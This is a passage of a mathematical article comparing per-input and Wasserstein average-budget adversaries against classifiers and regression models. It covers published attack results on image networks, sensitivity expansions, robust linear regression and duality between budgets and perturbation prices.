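If the per-input attack adds 1 percentage point of errors, the average-budget attack adds 6.7 points at order 2 and 14.1 at order 1. If the per-input attack adds only 0.01 points, the average-budget attack at order 2 still adds 0.31, which is 31 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the budget shrinks, because a small per-input budget is useless for nearly all inputs, while the average-budget attacker can pool the whole budget and use it on inputs near the boundary.

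### Attacks on image classifiers

Carrying out this attack on a neural network requires finding the distances $r_i$, which is generally intractable, so researchers search for nearby errors instead.

For some years, even researchers who used average budgets to motivate their training methods tested the resulting networks with per-input attacks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed what they believe was the first attack with an average budget. It is a version of PGD in which all images share one budget. At order 2, each step moves images with steeper loss farther, and a projection then brings the whole data set back into the Wasserstein ball.

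They tested it on leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that withstand per-input attacks well. With a max-norm radius of 8/255 (8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale), AutoAttack, a standard combination of per-input attacks, left an average accuracy of 57.66%. An optimal attacker at order 2 must do at least as well. Yet the new attack left 61.32% when it maximised cross-entropy, and 79.00% when it maximised a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. Both losses keep rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack spent budget on images that were already misclassified. When Bai and colleagues set the second loss to zero for every misclassified image, accuracy fell to 45.46%. With a Euclidean radius of 1/2, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.69% to 61.69%, compared with 75.78% under AutoAttack.

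Even with the corrected loss, the attack does not solve the knapsack problem. It can spend budget on an image without causing an error, or move an image well past the nearest error. Le and colleagues avoid most of this waste by searching for errors and allocating the budget in separate steps.

The first stage of their attack searches for an error near each correctly classified image. It selects the highest-scoring incorrect classes (three for CIFAR-10) and moves towards each in steps of $\varepsilon/4$, in the direction that most raises that class's score relative to the correct class's. When the predicted label changes, it halves the interval between the last correct point and the first error eight times to find a point close to the boundary. It keeps the error nearest to the original image across all the searches. Other attacks can also supply candidate points.

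The second stage is a linear programme that distributes each image's mass to maximise the error rate within the budget. If each image has one candidate error, this is the knapsack with the distances found by the search in place of the true $r_i$.

The following table gives the lowest accuracies found, in percent, for four networks. ResNet-18 is a fairly small network and WRN-94-16 a very large one. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000.

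| Data and network | Radius $\varepsilon$ | No attack | $p=\infty$ | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.82 | 42.57 | 28.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 52.92 | 25.26 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

The formula for evenly spread inputs fits these results surprisingly well, given that the budgets are not small. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the per-input attack removes 29 percentage points of accuracy. From that number alone, the formula predicts losses of 63 points at order 2 and 76 at order 1, and the actual losses were 59 and 72. For WRN-94-16, it predicts 49 and 63, and the actual losses were 51 and 65. For the other two networks, it predicts that no image will still be classified correctly at either order, and almost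 none were. It also gives rough equivalent radii for the ResNet-18 of $2.2\varepsilon$ at order 2 and $2.6\varepsilon$ at order 1, or about 17/255 and 21/255.

Much of the improvement over the earlier attack comes from allocating the budget better. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at order 2, the attack of Bai and colleagues on its own reduced accuracy to 46.71%. When Le and colleagues ran that attack at radii $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$, refined its errors by halving and used the linear programme to distribute the mass, accuracy fell to 31.42%. Their own search lowered it to 25.19%.

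The halving step matters because moving an input further uses more of an average budget. Adding it to four existing attacks lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at orders 1 and 2. With a per-input budget, it made almost no difference to three of the four, because any error within $\varepsilon$ counts equally. This also explains why AutoAttack is the strongest per-input attack on the three ResNet-18 networks but not the strongest at order 1 or 2. It is good at finding some error within a given radius, while the knapsack problem calls for the nearest one.

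All these accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that an optimal attacker can't flip. When a search misses the nearest error, it overestimates the perturbation needed to flip that input, so the knapsack can flip fewer inputs within the budget. Sixteen steps of $\varepsilon/4$ also cannot go beyond $4\varepsilon$, which probably affects the results at order 1. On the CIFAR-100 network, the search by Le and colleagues left 2.03% of images correctly classified, even though candidates from the earlier attack left none. The budget was therefore large enough to flip every image, and the search most likely found no error within reach for the remaining 2.03%.

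The published search has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, which could bias the results the other way. If the code has no such step either, some of the errors it finds are on invalid images, and an attacker restricted to valid images would do less harm.

Bai and colleagues also estimate a lower bound on robust accuracy. They compute it from the gradients of the loss at the original images, which takes about a second per hundred images, compared with several minutes or more for AutoAttack. But the estimate is only accurate for small budgets. At a per-input radius of 8/255, it was higher than the accuracy they measured under attack for some networks, so it is not a certified lower bound.

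At order 2, this estimate can also fall much too slowly when the radius $\varepsilon$ is small. It falls linearly with the radius, whereas the errors grow like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ if inputs are spread evenly up to the boundary. The theorem behind the estimate excludes this case by assuming that the classes are well separated, so that small attacks rarely succeed. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the table.

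### When a long move changes the right label

An average budget allows some inputs to be moved far, and the rule that labels stay fixed is doubtful for those inputs. If a changed picture now shows something else and the classifier correctly recognises it, the zero-one loss still counts an error, so the error rate may include correct answers.

I expect this to matter little for the networks above, though there are no human judgements of the attacked images to confirm it. The optimal attacker never moves an input farther than $R$, because it could instead cause an error on an input that needs a smaller move. The rough formula puts $R$ between 2 and 3.2 times $\varepsilon$ for the two CIFAR-10 networks, or at most about a tenth of the brightness range. A change of that size is often visible but will rarely make one object look like another.

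The objection becomes more serious as classifiers improve, because the attacker must then move images further to cause errors. Suppose that a perfect classifier always agrees with what an image shows, and that every image is at a max-norm distance of 0.5 from the nearest image of something else. A per-input attacker with a radius of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ causes no errors. An average-budget attacker with the same $\varepsilon$ can move a share $(\varepsilon/0.5)^p$ of the images across, which gives an error rate of 6.3% at order $p = 1$ and 0.4% at order $p = 2$. Each of these "errors" is a correct answer to an image that now shows something else. A low error rate measured under an average budget may therefore consist largely of such cases.

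One reply is to cap the distance by making the transport cost infinite for any move beyond a chosen length, as it already is for changes of label. Inputs whose nearest error is beyond the cap then drop out of the knapsack problem. The attacker's error rate becomes the smaller of the rate the average budget achieves without a cap and the rate a per-input attacker achieves with the cap as its radius. In the example with ten inputs, a cap of 3 leaves six inputs within reach. The attacker flips all six at both order 1 and order 2, so the error rate is 60% in both cases, and at order 2 it has 17.25 of its 40 units left over. A cap of 4 makes no difference at order 2, because the attacker moved no input farther than that without a cap.

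I think the cap only partly answers the objection, because it is the same for every image, while the amount of change that makes a label wrong varies. A few strokes can turn a 1 into a 7, but the same amount of change to a picture of a lorry leaves it recognisable as a lorry. To be safe for the images whose correct labels change most easily, the cap may have to be as low as $\varepsilon$. The average budget then no longer restricts anything, and the attack is an ordinary per-input one. Ideally, the rule would forbid exactly those moves that change what a person sees, but applying it would require a person, or a reliable substitute, to judge the candidate images.

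### Which attackers have an average budget

A per-input budget suits an attacker who has to get each input past an inspection. If moderators look at every picture uploaded to a website, for example, altering one picture only slightly does not make a large change to another less conspicuous, so the attacker cannot transfer unused budget between pictures. A per-input budget also suits many unconnected attackers who each alter one input, since they share no resources.

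An average budget is realistic only if one party controls many inputs and faces a limit on the total change. This could be a group of fraudsters with a fixed amount of labour for altering documents, or an intruder in a data feed whose owner monitors only the average deviation from normal. The order $p$ then describes how the amount of budget an alteration uses grows with its size. At order 1, a change twice as large uses twice as much of the budget, and at order 2 it uses four times as much. An attacker's real constraints are unlikely to follow a norm on pixel values closely.

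If the owner of the feed also inspects individual inputs, the attacker faces both limits, and an average budget with a cap on each input's perturbation describes the situation better than either budget alone. An attacker who can always add more perturbation has no fixed budget, and a penalty per unit of perturbation describes this case better.

Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and the data distribution perfectly. Under the zero-one loss, however, the attacker does not need to see all the inputs in advance. It could estimate $R$ from a sample of similar inputs, then handle each input as it arrives, moving it to its nearest error if that error is within $R$ and leaving it unchanged otherwise. Finding each input's nearest error is harder, and requires access to the network or a good copy of it.

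In much of DRO there is no human attacker. *It's All in the Mix* (2023) describes the adversary as "nature", an imaginary opponent. The budget then limits how much future data may differ from past data, and an average budget often suits this purpose better. A new camera might blur a few photographs badly and leave most of them unchanged, and a small per-input budget would rule out that kind of change. But the blurred photographs would not be chosen for being near the decision boundary, so the knapsack will usually overestimate the errors that the change causes.

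Sometimes the worst case is itself useful. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train a neural network to transform the data into the worst distribution within an average budget of order 2. One use they propose is stress-testing a power grid with limited historical records. The attack would search for conditions the grid has not yet experienced that could cause a catastrophic failure, and the budget would limit how far these conditions depart from the record.

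## How much more an average budget raises a smooth loss

Under the zero-one loss, the average-budget attacker's relative advantage grows without limit as the budget shrinks, because a small move raises the loss only if it crosses a decision boundary. Under a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, even a tiny move in the right direction raises the loss, so both attackers gain in proportion to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The ratio of their gains approaches a constant that depends on how much the sensitivity of the loss varies between inputs.

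### The first-order gain

Write $g(x,y)=\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)\|_*$ for the sensitivity of the loss at one example. An attacker who moves $x$ a short distance $t$ in the best direction gains about $t\,g$. With an average budget, the attacker chooses a distance for every input so as to maximise $\mathbb{E}[t\,g]$ while keeping $\mathbb{E}[t^p]\le\varepsilon^p$. Hölder's inequality limits what this can achieve:

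$$\mathbb{E}[t\,g]\le\bigl(\mathbb{E}[t^p]\bigr)^{1/p}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\bigr)^{1/q}\le\varepsilon\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\bigr)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The attacker reaches the limit by making $t^p$ proportional to $g^q$. This gives the expansion

$$V_p(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^q\bigr)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),$$

where $V(0)$ is the loss without an attack and $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ as the budget shrinks. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved it for every finite order above 1, under conditions that come up below.

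At $p=\infty$, $q$ is 1 and the attacker gains $\varepsilon$ times the mean gradient norm. At $p=2$, $q$ is also 2, and the gain is $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square. If $G$ stands for $(\mathbb{E}[g^q])^{1/q}$, the best distance for each input is

$$t=\varepsilon\,\Bigl(\frac{g}{G}\Bigr)^{q-1}.$$

Suppose that four inputs have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 9.

| Order $p$ | Move of each flat input | Move of the steep input | First-order gain |
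| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.03$\varepsilon$ | 2.51$\varepsilon$ | 5.68$\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | 0.22$\varepsilon$ | 1.96$\varepsilon$ | 4.58$\varepsilon$ |
| 4 | 0.66$\varepsilon$ | 1.36$\varepsilon$ | 3.56$\varepsilon$ |
| $\infty$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 3$\varepsilon$ |

If all four norms were 3, the gain would be $3\varepsilon$ at every order in the table. In general, the order-2 attacker gains $\sqrt{1+c^2}$ times as much as the per-input attacker, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the gradient norms divided by their mean. The ratio is large only when a few inputs account for most of the sensitivity. If 1% of inputs have equal, nonzero gradient norms and the rest have zero gradient, the ratio is 10 at order 2 and 3.2 at order 4.

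At $p=\infty$ the exponent $q-1$ in the formula for $t$ is zero, so every input moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Bai and colleagues point out that this is the fast gradient sign method if the max norm measures distance. Repeating it with a projection gives PGD. At $p=2$ the signs stay the same, but the step sizes differ between inputs. Suppose two inputs have gradients $(3,-4)$ and $(1,0)$, with dual norms of 7 and 1 and a root mean square of 5. The attacker changes each coordinate of the first input by $1.4\varepsilon$ and the first coordinate of the second by only $0.2\varepsilon$, for a mean gain of $5\varepsilon$ instead of $4\varepsilon$. To choose these steps, the attacker needs to know $G$, which depends on the whole data set, whereas a per-input attacker can treat each input separately.

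### How small the budget has to be

The second gradient in that example is zero in its second coordinate, so the attacker can move that coordinate by up to the same $0.2\varepsilon$ in either direction without affecting the first-order gain. Bartl and colleagues exclude such ties by assuming that the best direction is unique, so their theorem as stated does not cover the max norm. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) states the expansion for order 2 with max-norm moves and a loss whose slope is bounded. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) allows any norm and includes $p=\infty$, but requires the gradient to change gradually.

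Their approach also bounds the error. If the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance, then the loss of an input moved by $t$ differs from the straight-line prediction by at most $Ht^2$. For any order of 2 or more, the mean of $t^2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the total error is at most $H\varepsilon^2$. The expansion is therefore reliable when $H\varepsilon$ is small compared with the typical gradient norm. This condition can fail for a well-trained classifier even at modest budgets, because its gradients at the data are tiny.

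For a linear classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the margin, the score in favour of the correct label. Suppose the inputs are scaled so that a move of length 1 can lower $z$ by 1, and every input has $z=5$, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%. The slope is then 0.0067 at every input, so the expansion predicts a gain of $0.0067\varepsilon$ at every order above 1.

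With $\varepsilon=1$, the per-input attacker raises the mean loss by 0.011. At order 2, the average-budget attacker can use its whole budget to move 1% of the inputs by 10. This raises the loss of each by 5 and the mean loss by 0.05, more than four times as much. Such long moves beat the per-input attack once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.15. The rule that the two attackers differ only where sensitivity varies between inputs therefore holds only for small enough budgets. At larger ones, the average-budget attacker can also exploit the rise in sensitivity as a single input moves further.

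Bartl and colleagues' expansion assumes that the data have zero probability of lying on the boundary of the input space. Photographs with fully black or fully white pixels do lie there, so for them the formula may count gains that would require pixel values below 0 or above 1. If the gradient is zero at every input, the first-order term vanishes and the comparison depends on higher-order terms, which *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) studies.

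### Linear regression, where the answer is exact

For linear regression with squared loss, we can compare the attackers at any budget. The model predicts $\beta\cdot x$, and its residual on example $i$ is $r_i=\beta\cdot x_i-y_i$. Moving the input by $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t\|\beta\|_*$, so the worst loss within that distance is $(|r_i|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2$. The formula with chosen radii, which Stefansson and colleagues proved exact for this model from order 2 upwards, becomes

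$$V_p(\varepsilon)=\sup_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\Bigl\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2\;:\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p\Bigr\}.$$

It is exact because the attacker gains nothing by splitting an input between destinations. As a function of the cost $t^p$, the loss contains only the powers $1/p$ and $2/p$. Both are at most 1 when $p\ge2$, so each extra unit of cost raises the loss by no more than the previous unit did. Splitting an input between a low-cost and a high-cost destination therefore raises the loss no more than sending all of it to a destination at the average cost.

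At $p=\infty$, every radius is $\varepsilon$ and the result is the loss that adversarial training of a linear regression minimises:

$$V_\infty(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

At $p=2$, the triangle inequality for root mean squares gives

$$V_2(\varepsilon)=\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Bigr)^2,$$

and the attacker attains it by choosing radii in proportion to the residuals. If the max norm measures the moves, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and minimising $V_2$ is the same as fitting a square-root Lasso. Statisticians use this method, which adds a penalty on that sum to the root mean square residual, to obtain models with few non-zero coefficients.

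Take two examples with residuals 1 and 3, and let $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=1$. Without an attack, the mean loss is 5. A per-input attacker raises the residuals to 2 and 4, and the loss to 10. An attacker with an average budget of order 2 uses radii of $0.45\varepsilon$ and $1.34\varepsilon$, which raise the residuals to 1.45 and 4.34 and the loss to 10.47. At order 4, the radii are $0.85\varepsilon$ and $1.10\varepsilon$, and the loss is 10.13.

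Expanding the squares gives $V_\infty$ and $V_2$ two terms in common, the original loss and $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. The remaining term is $2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ times the mean absolute residual in $V_\infty$, and $2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ times the root mean square residual in $V_2$. So $V_2$ exceeds $V_\infty$ by exactly the amount that the first-order expansion predicts, however large the budget. The order-2 attacker's relative advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because the shared squared term grows faster than this difference. In the example, its gain exceeds the per-input attacker's by nearly 12% for tiny budgets, by 9% at $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=1$ and by 3% at $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*=10$.

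If the model fits every example exactly, all attackers of order 2 or higher cause the same loss, $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. This explains a result of Stefansson and colleagues about models with more coefficients than examples. When the radius is small enough, robust training returns the exact fit with the smallest $\|\beta\|_*$. The radius up to which this holds is at least as large at order 2 as at higher orders, even though the order-2 attacker is stronger. Moving away from an exact fit creates residuals, and the order-2 attacker gets its advantage from unequal residuals.

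At the other extreme, when the radius is large enough, it is best to set all the coefficients to zero and ignore the inputs. This happens at a smaller radius against the order-2 attacker. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the mean absolute output at $p=\infty$ and to the root mean square output at $p=2$. With outputs of size 1 and 3, it is 11% smaller at $p=2$.

Stefansson and colleagues also ask how well robust regression recovers a true linear model from noisy data. They measure the mean squared difference between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs, with no attacker present. If the noise is Gaussian, the inputs are bounded, and the radius is a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\log d/n}$ for $d$ coefficients, then with high probability this error falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ at every order from 2 to $\infty$. The radius does not depend on the noise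 level, which is usually unknown.

The faster rate of $1/n$ also requires that the moves be measured in the max norm and that the inputs satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which means that changing the coefficients mainly in a few places always changes the predictions noticeably. The bound is useful mainly when few of the true coefficients are nonzero. In simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and $\infty$, the error fell like $1/n$ with ten independent inputs and like $1/\sqrt n$ with two correlated ones. The theorems give only upper bounds, so they don't show whether some data sets favour one order over another.

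### When the loss grows too fast

Below order 2, the formula with chosen radii stops being exact for squared loss, and the true worst-case loss is infinite for every model with a non-zero coefficient. As in the earlier example with the loss $x^2$, the attacker sends an ever smaller share $s$ of the mass ever farther. If that mass moves in the direction that enlarges the residual, its contribution to the mean loss is at least

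$$\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2\,s^{\,1-2/p}.$$

For $p<2$ the exponent is negative, so the contribution grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. For $p=1.5$, moving one part in a million contributes $100\,\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. For $p=2$ the exponent is zero, so the contribution stays bounded.

An attacker who can split inputs can raise the mean loss without limit, but one who must move each input whole cannot. With the residuals of 1 and 3 and $p=1$, the best attack without splitting uses the whole budget on the larger residual, which becomes 5, and the mean loss is 13. A per-input budget also bounds the loss in this model, since no example's loss can exceed $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$.

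For the same residuals at order 1.5, the first-order formula gives a finite gain of $4.82\,\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, although the true gain is infinite for any positive $\varepsilon$. Bartl and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the gradient of the loss grow no faster than the power $p-1$ of the distance from the origin, so that the loss grows no faster than the power $p$. Squared loss fails this condition below order 2. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier or a ReLU network grows only linearly, so its worst-case value is finite at every order from 1 upwards.

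### Order 1 and the steepest slope anywhere

As $p$ falls to 1, $q$ rises to $\infty$, and the first-order formula tends to the largest gradient norm in the data. At $p=1$, the attacker can often do better than this formula. Moving a given mass then uses the same budget per unit of distance, however long the move, so the attacker can send a little mass to wherever the loss is steepest, even if that is far away.

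Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the steepest average slope between any two inputs in the whole space. No attack can gain more than $L$ per unit of distance, so $V_1(\varepsilon)\le V(0)+\varepsilon L$. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy on an unbounded input space, Gao and colleagues show that this is an equality at every radius:

$$V_1(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_* .$$

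In the example where every margin is 5, the order-1 attacker therefore gains $\varepsilon$, about 150 times the gain predicted from the slope at the data. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) construct attacks that approach this value. The attacks move a vanishing share of one training example's weight farther and farther away and leave everything else in place.

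The attacker has to split inputs here because cross-entropy reaches its steepest slope only at infinity. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, has its steepest slope wherever the margin is below 1. If one training example already has such a margin, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the attacker can do just as well without splitting any input, for instance by using the entire budget on that example.

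For a general smooth loss, the largest gradient norm in a finite sample can be well below $L$. Gao and colleagues prove that this maximum approaches $L$ as the sample grows if the data have a continuous density on the whole space. Their proof relies on far-away points, which don't exist for images because images occupy a bounded region, so $V(0)+\varepsilon L$ may be much too high. It is still an upper bound, and it also holds for every higher order $p$ because $V_p\le V_1$.

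### Robustness as a penalty on sensitivity

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the training loss to discourage models that fit the sample too closely. The expansion shows that training against a small budget adds such a penalty, to first order. The penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the mean gradient norm against a per-input attacker, and $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square of the gradient norms under an average budget of order 2. For the linear models above, the penalty at order 1 uses the Lipschitz constant instead. Gao and colleagues note that researchers had already used gradient penalties as heuristics in deep learning, including in adversarial training.

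The choice between a per-input and an average budget can change which model looks better. Suppose two models have the same ordinary loss on four inputs. One has gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the other has 3, 3, 3 and 3.5. The per-input attacker raises the first model's loss slightly less than the second's, by $3\varepsilon$ compared with $3.13\varepsilon$. The order-2 attacker raises the first model's loss far more, by $4.58\varepsilon$ compared with $3.13\varepsilon$.

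Retraining the model helps little when the budget is very small. Bartl and colleagues show that the worst-case loss rises at the same initial rate whether one retrains the model for each budget or keeps one that was optimal without an attacker. If several models tie for the lowest ordinary loss, the rate is that of the model least sensitive to attack.

They also calculate how the coefficients change in order-2 regression when the inputs are scaled to be uncorrelated with a mean square of 1. With max-norm moves, each coefficient moves towards zero by about $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square residual. With Euclidean moves, all the coefficients shrink by the same proportion. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and ten coefficients, the approximation for max-norm moves was close to the exact solution.

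### Why cross-entropy misdirects an average budget

Researchers often attack a classifier by raising its cross-entropy, although they want to cause errors. With a per-input budget, this substitution does limited harm because perturbing one image leaves the budget for the others unchanged. With an average budget, it wastes perturbation on images the classifier already gets wrong, as happened in the attacks on image classifiers.

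The gradient explains this, because with two classes the cross-entropy changes at a rate of $1-\pi$ per unit of change in the margin, where $\pi$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. This rate is close to 0 for images the classifier confidently gets right and close to 1 for images it confidently gets wrong. For four images with $\pi$ equal to 0.99, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.01, and margins equally sensitive to the input, the initial step at order 2 divides the squared-distance budget in proportion to $(1-\pi)^2$, so 92% of it goes to the two images that are already misclassified. This is the best initial step for raising the mean cross-entropy, but that 92% cannot raise the error rate.

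Bai and colleagues' remedy is a rectified loss, which is set to 0 on misclassified images. For a correctly classified image, they take the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negate the result. This loss lies between $-1$ and 0 and reaches 0 at the decision boundary. On a misclassified image the gradient is also zero, so the image does not move any further under the formula for $t$.

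They explain that an effective attacker should also perturb images far from the boundary more aggressively. The knapsack argument supports this only for images within the equivalent radius $R$ of an error. Among these, images farther from an error need larger perturbations, but images beyond $R$ should be left unchanged. The rectified loss does not enforce this cutoff, since its gradient measures how fast the score gap closes, not how far away the boundary is.

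The rectified loss is flat on misclassified images, which makes it useful for attacks but unsuitable for fitting a model, because the training algorithm has no gradient to correct those errors. Bai and colleagues (2025) therefore use the rectified loss to choose the perturbations and cross-entropy to update the model's parameters.

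## A price on perturbation in place of a budget

An attacker with an average budget has to weigh every input against every other, because whatever it spends on one image is no longer available for the rest. A price removes this coupling. The penalised attacker may perturb as much as it likes but pays $\gamma$ for each unit of cost, so it can decide about each input separately. The most it can get from one input is the robust surrogate:

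$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\sup_{x'}\bigl\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\,d(x',x)^p\bigr\}.$$

At a very high price, moving rarely pays and the surrogate is close to the ordinary loss. As the price falls, the surrogate rises. It determines the worst-case loss under an average budget through a duality formula, which holds for every $\varepsilon>0$:

$$V_p(\varepsilon)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Bigl\{\gamma\,\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

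Blanchet and Murthy (2016) proved the formula for a broad class of transport costs in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. Gao and Kleywegt published a very similar result a few days later in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. The formula replaces a search over all the distributions in a ball with a search over one number. Blanchet and Murthy used it to bound, for example, the probability that an insurer is ruined when the model of its reserves is only approximate.

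### Why the best price gives the exact answer

Any price $\gamma \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the expected loss that an attack within the average budget can cause. Take an attack whose mean cost $k$ is at most $\rho=\varepsilon^p$, and write its expected loss as (expected loss $-\,\gamma k$) $+\,\gamma k$. The bracketed term is the penalised attacker's objective, so it is at most $\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$. The remaining term is at most $\gamma\rho$, so the expected loss is at most $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$.

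To show that some price makes this bound exact, Zhang and colleagues look at the worst-case loss as a function of the cost budget, $v(\rho)=V_p(\rho^{1/p})$. This function is concave, as the earlier argument about mixing two attacks showed. Now lower a straight line of slope $\gamma$ until it touches the graph of $v$. The line meets the vertical axis at the highest value of $v(\rho')-\gamma\rho'$ over all budgets $\rho'$, which is exactly what the penalised attacker can achieve. Its height at $\rho$ is therefore $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$. Through every point of a concave graph with $\rho>0$ there is a line that touches the graph there and lies nowhere below it, and the slope of that line is the price that makes the bound exact. (Describing a curve by the intercepts of such lines is a Legendre transform. The proof applies it twice, once to pass from budgets to prices and once to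 return.)

The price is the rate at which the worst-case loss increases with the attacker's budget.

The argument relies on the penalised attacker's best total being equal to the mean of its best results on single inputs. This equality is obvious for a finite data set, but for a continuous distribution it again depends on measurability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality formula holds exactly when this equality does. Both hold for any measurable loss if the cost is a power of a distance on a complete separable space.

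The formula can fail at $\rho=0$. Zhang and colleagues take a single input at 0 and a loss that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With a budget of zero the attacker causes no loss, but with any positive budget it can cause a loss of 1. The right-hand side of the formula is continuous in $\rho$, so it equals 1 even at $\rho=0$. The formula can also be true but useless, because if the loss grows faster than the transport cost, as squared loss does when the order $p$ is below 2, the surrogate is infinite at every price, and so is $V_p$.

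### Splitting mass removes the gap

The loss of a neural network is not concave in its input. When a maximisation problem is not concave, replacing a constraint with a penalty usually overestimates the maximum, and the difference is called a duality gap. There is no gap with a Wasserstein ball because the attacker can split the probability mass of an input among several perturbed points.

Let $G_i(k)$ be the highest loss that the attacker can reach by using $k$ of the budget on the whole of input $i$. Under the zero-one loss, this gain curve stays at 0 until $k=r_i^p$, the amount needed to reach the nearest error, and then jumps to 1. An attacker who can split the input can move half of its mass to the error with half that amount, or a tenth with a tenth, so the curve instead rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. For a general loss, splitting replaces the gain curve with its concave envelope,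 the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. The attacker then divides one budget among inputs with concave gain curves, and this problem has no duality gap.

The surrogate is the same for a gain curve and its envelope, because a line of fixed slope lowered onto either one stops at the same height. Using a price therefore always gives the damage of an attacker who can split inputs, even if the program that carries out the attack moves each input whole.

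In the earlier example of one input at distance 1 from an error, with $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the bound is $\gamma/2+(1-\gamma)$ for prices $\gamma\le 1$. Its minimum, at $\gamma=1$, is $\tfrac12$, which is the loss that an attacker can cause only by splitting the input.

### The ten inputs again

Under the zero-one loss, the surrogate of a correctly classified input at distance $r$ from its nearest error is $1-\gamma r^p$, or zero if that is negative. The attacker gains 1 from causing an error but incurs a penalty of $\gamma r^p$, and so leaves the input unchanged if the penalty exceeds the gain. In the example with inputs at distances $0.5, 1,\dots,5$, order 2 and $\varepsilon=2$, the budget $\rho$ is 4. Different values of $\gamma$ give the following bounds.

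| Price $\gamma$ | $\gamma\rho$ | Mean surrogate | Bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/25 | 0.160 | 0.615 | 0.775 |
| 1/16 | 0.250 | 0.481 | 0.731 |
| 1/9 | 0.444 | 0.347 | 0.792 |
| 1/4 | 1.000 | 0.213 | 1.213 |

The lowest bound is 73.1%, at $\gamma=1/16$, which matches the knapsack solution. At this $\gamma$, the attacker flips every input within a distance of $\sqrt{16}=4$ of an error, so $1/\gamma$ is the $p$-th power of the equivalent radius $R$.

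Blanchet and Murthy give two conditions that together characterise an optimal attack and its price. The attack must send all mass to points that attain the surrogate, and it must use the whole budget if the price is positive. If the price is zero, the budget is large enough to send all the mass to where the loss is highest. In the example, the penalised attacker certainly flips the seven nearest inputs, at a total cost of 35. Flipping the eighth costs exactly as much as it gains, because $16\times 1/16=1$, so the attacker is indifferent to it.

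This tie makes the realised budget jump. If the attacker leaves the eighth input alone, it spends 3.5 per input on average. If it takes the input, it spends 5.1. At a slightly higher price it spends at most 3.5 and at a slightly lower one at least 5.1, so no price leads an attacker who moves inputs whole to spend exactly 4. Blanchet and Murthy resolve the tie with a biased coin. Their formula gives a probability of

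$$\frac{4-3.5}{5.1-3.5}=\frac{5}{16}$$

for flipping the tied input, which is the same as the share that the knapsack solution moves. When the inputs lie at continuously varying distances, ties have no weight and the coin is unnecessary.

### One price or many

A per-input budget has a separate constraint for each input, so its natural dual has a separate multiplier for each:

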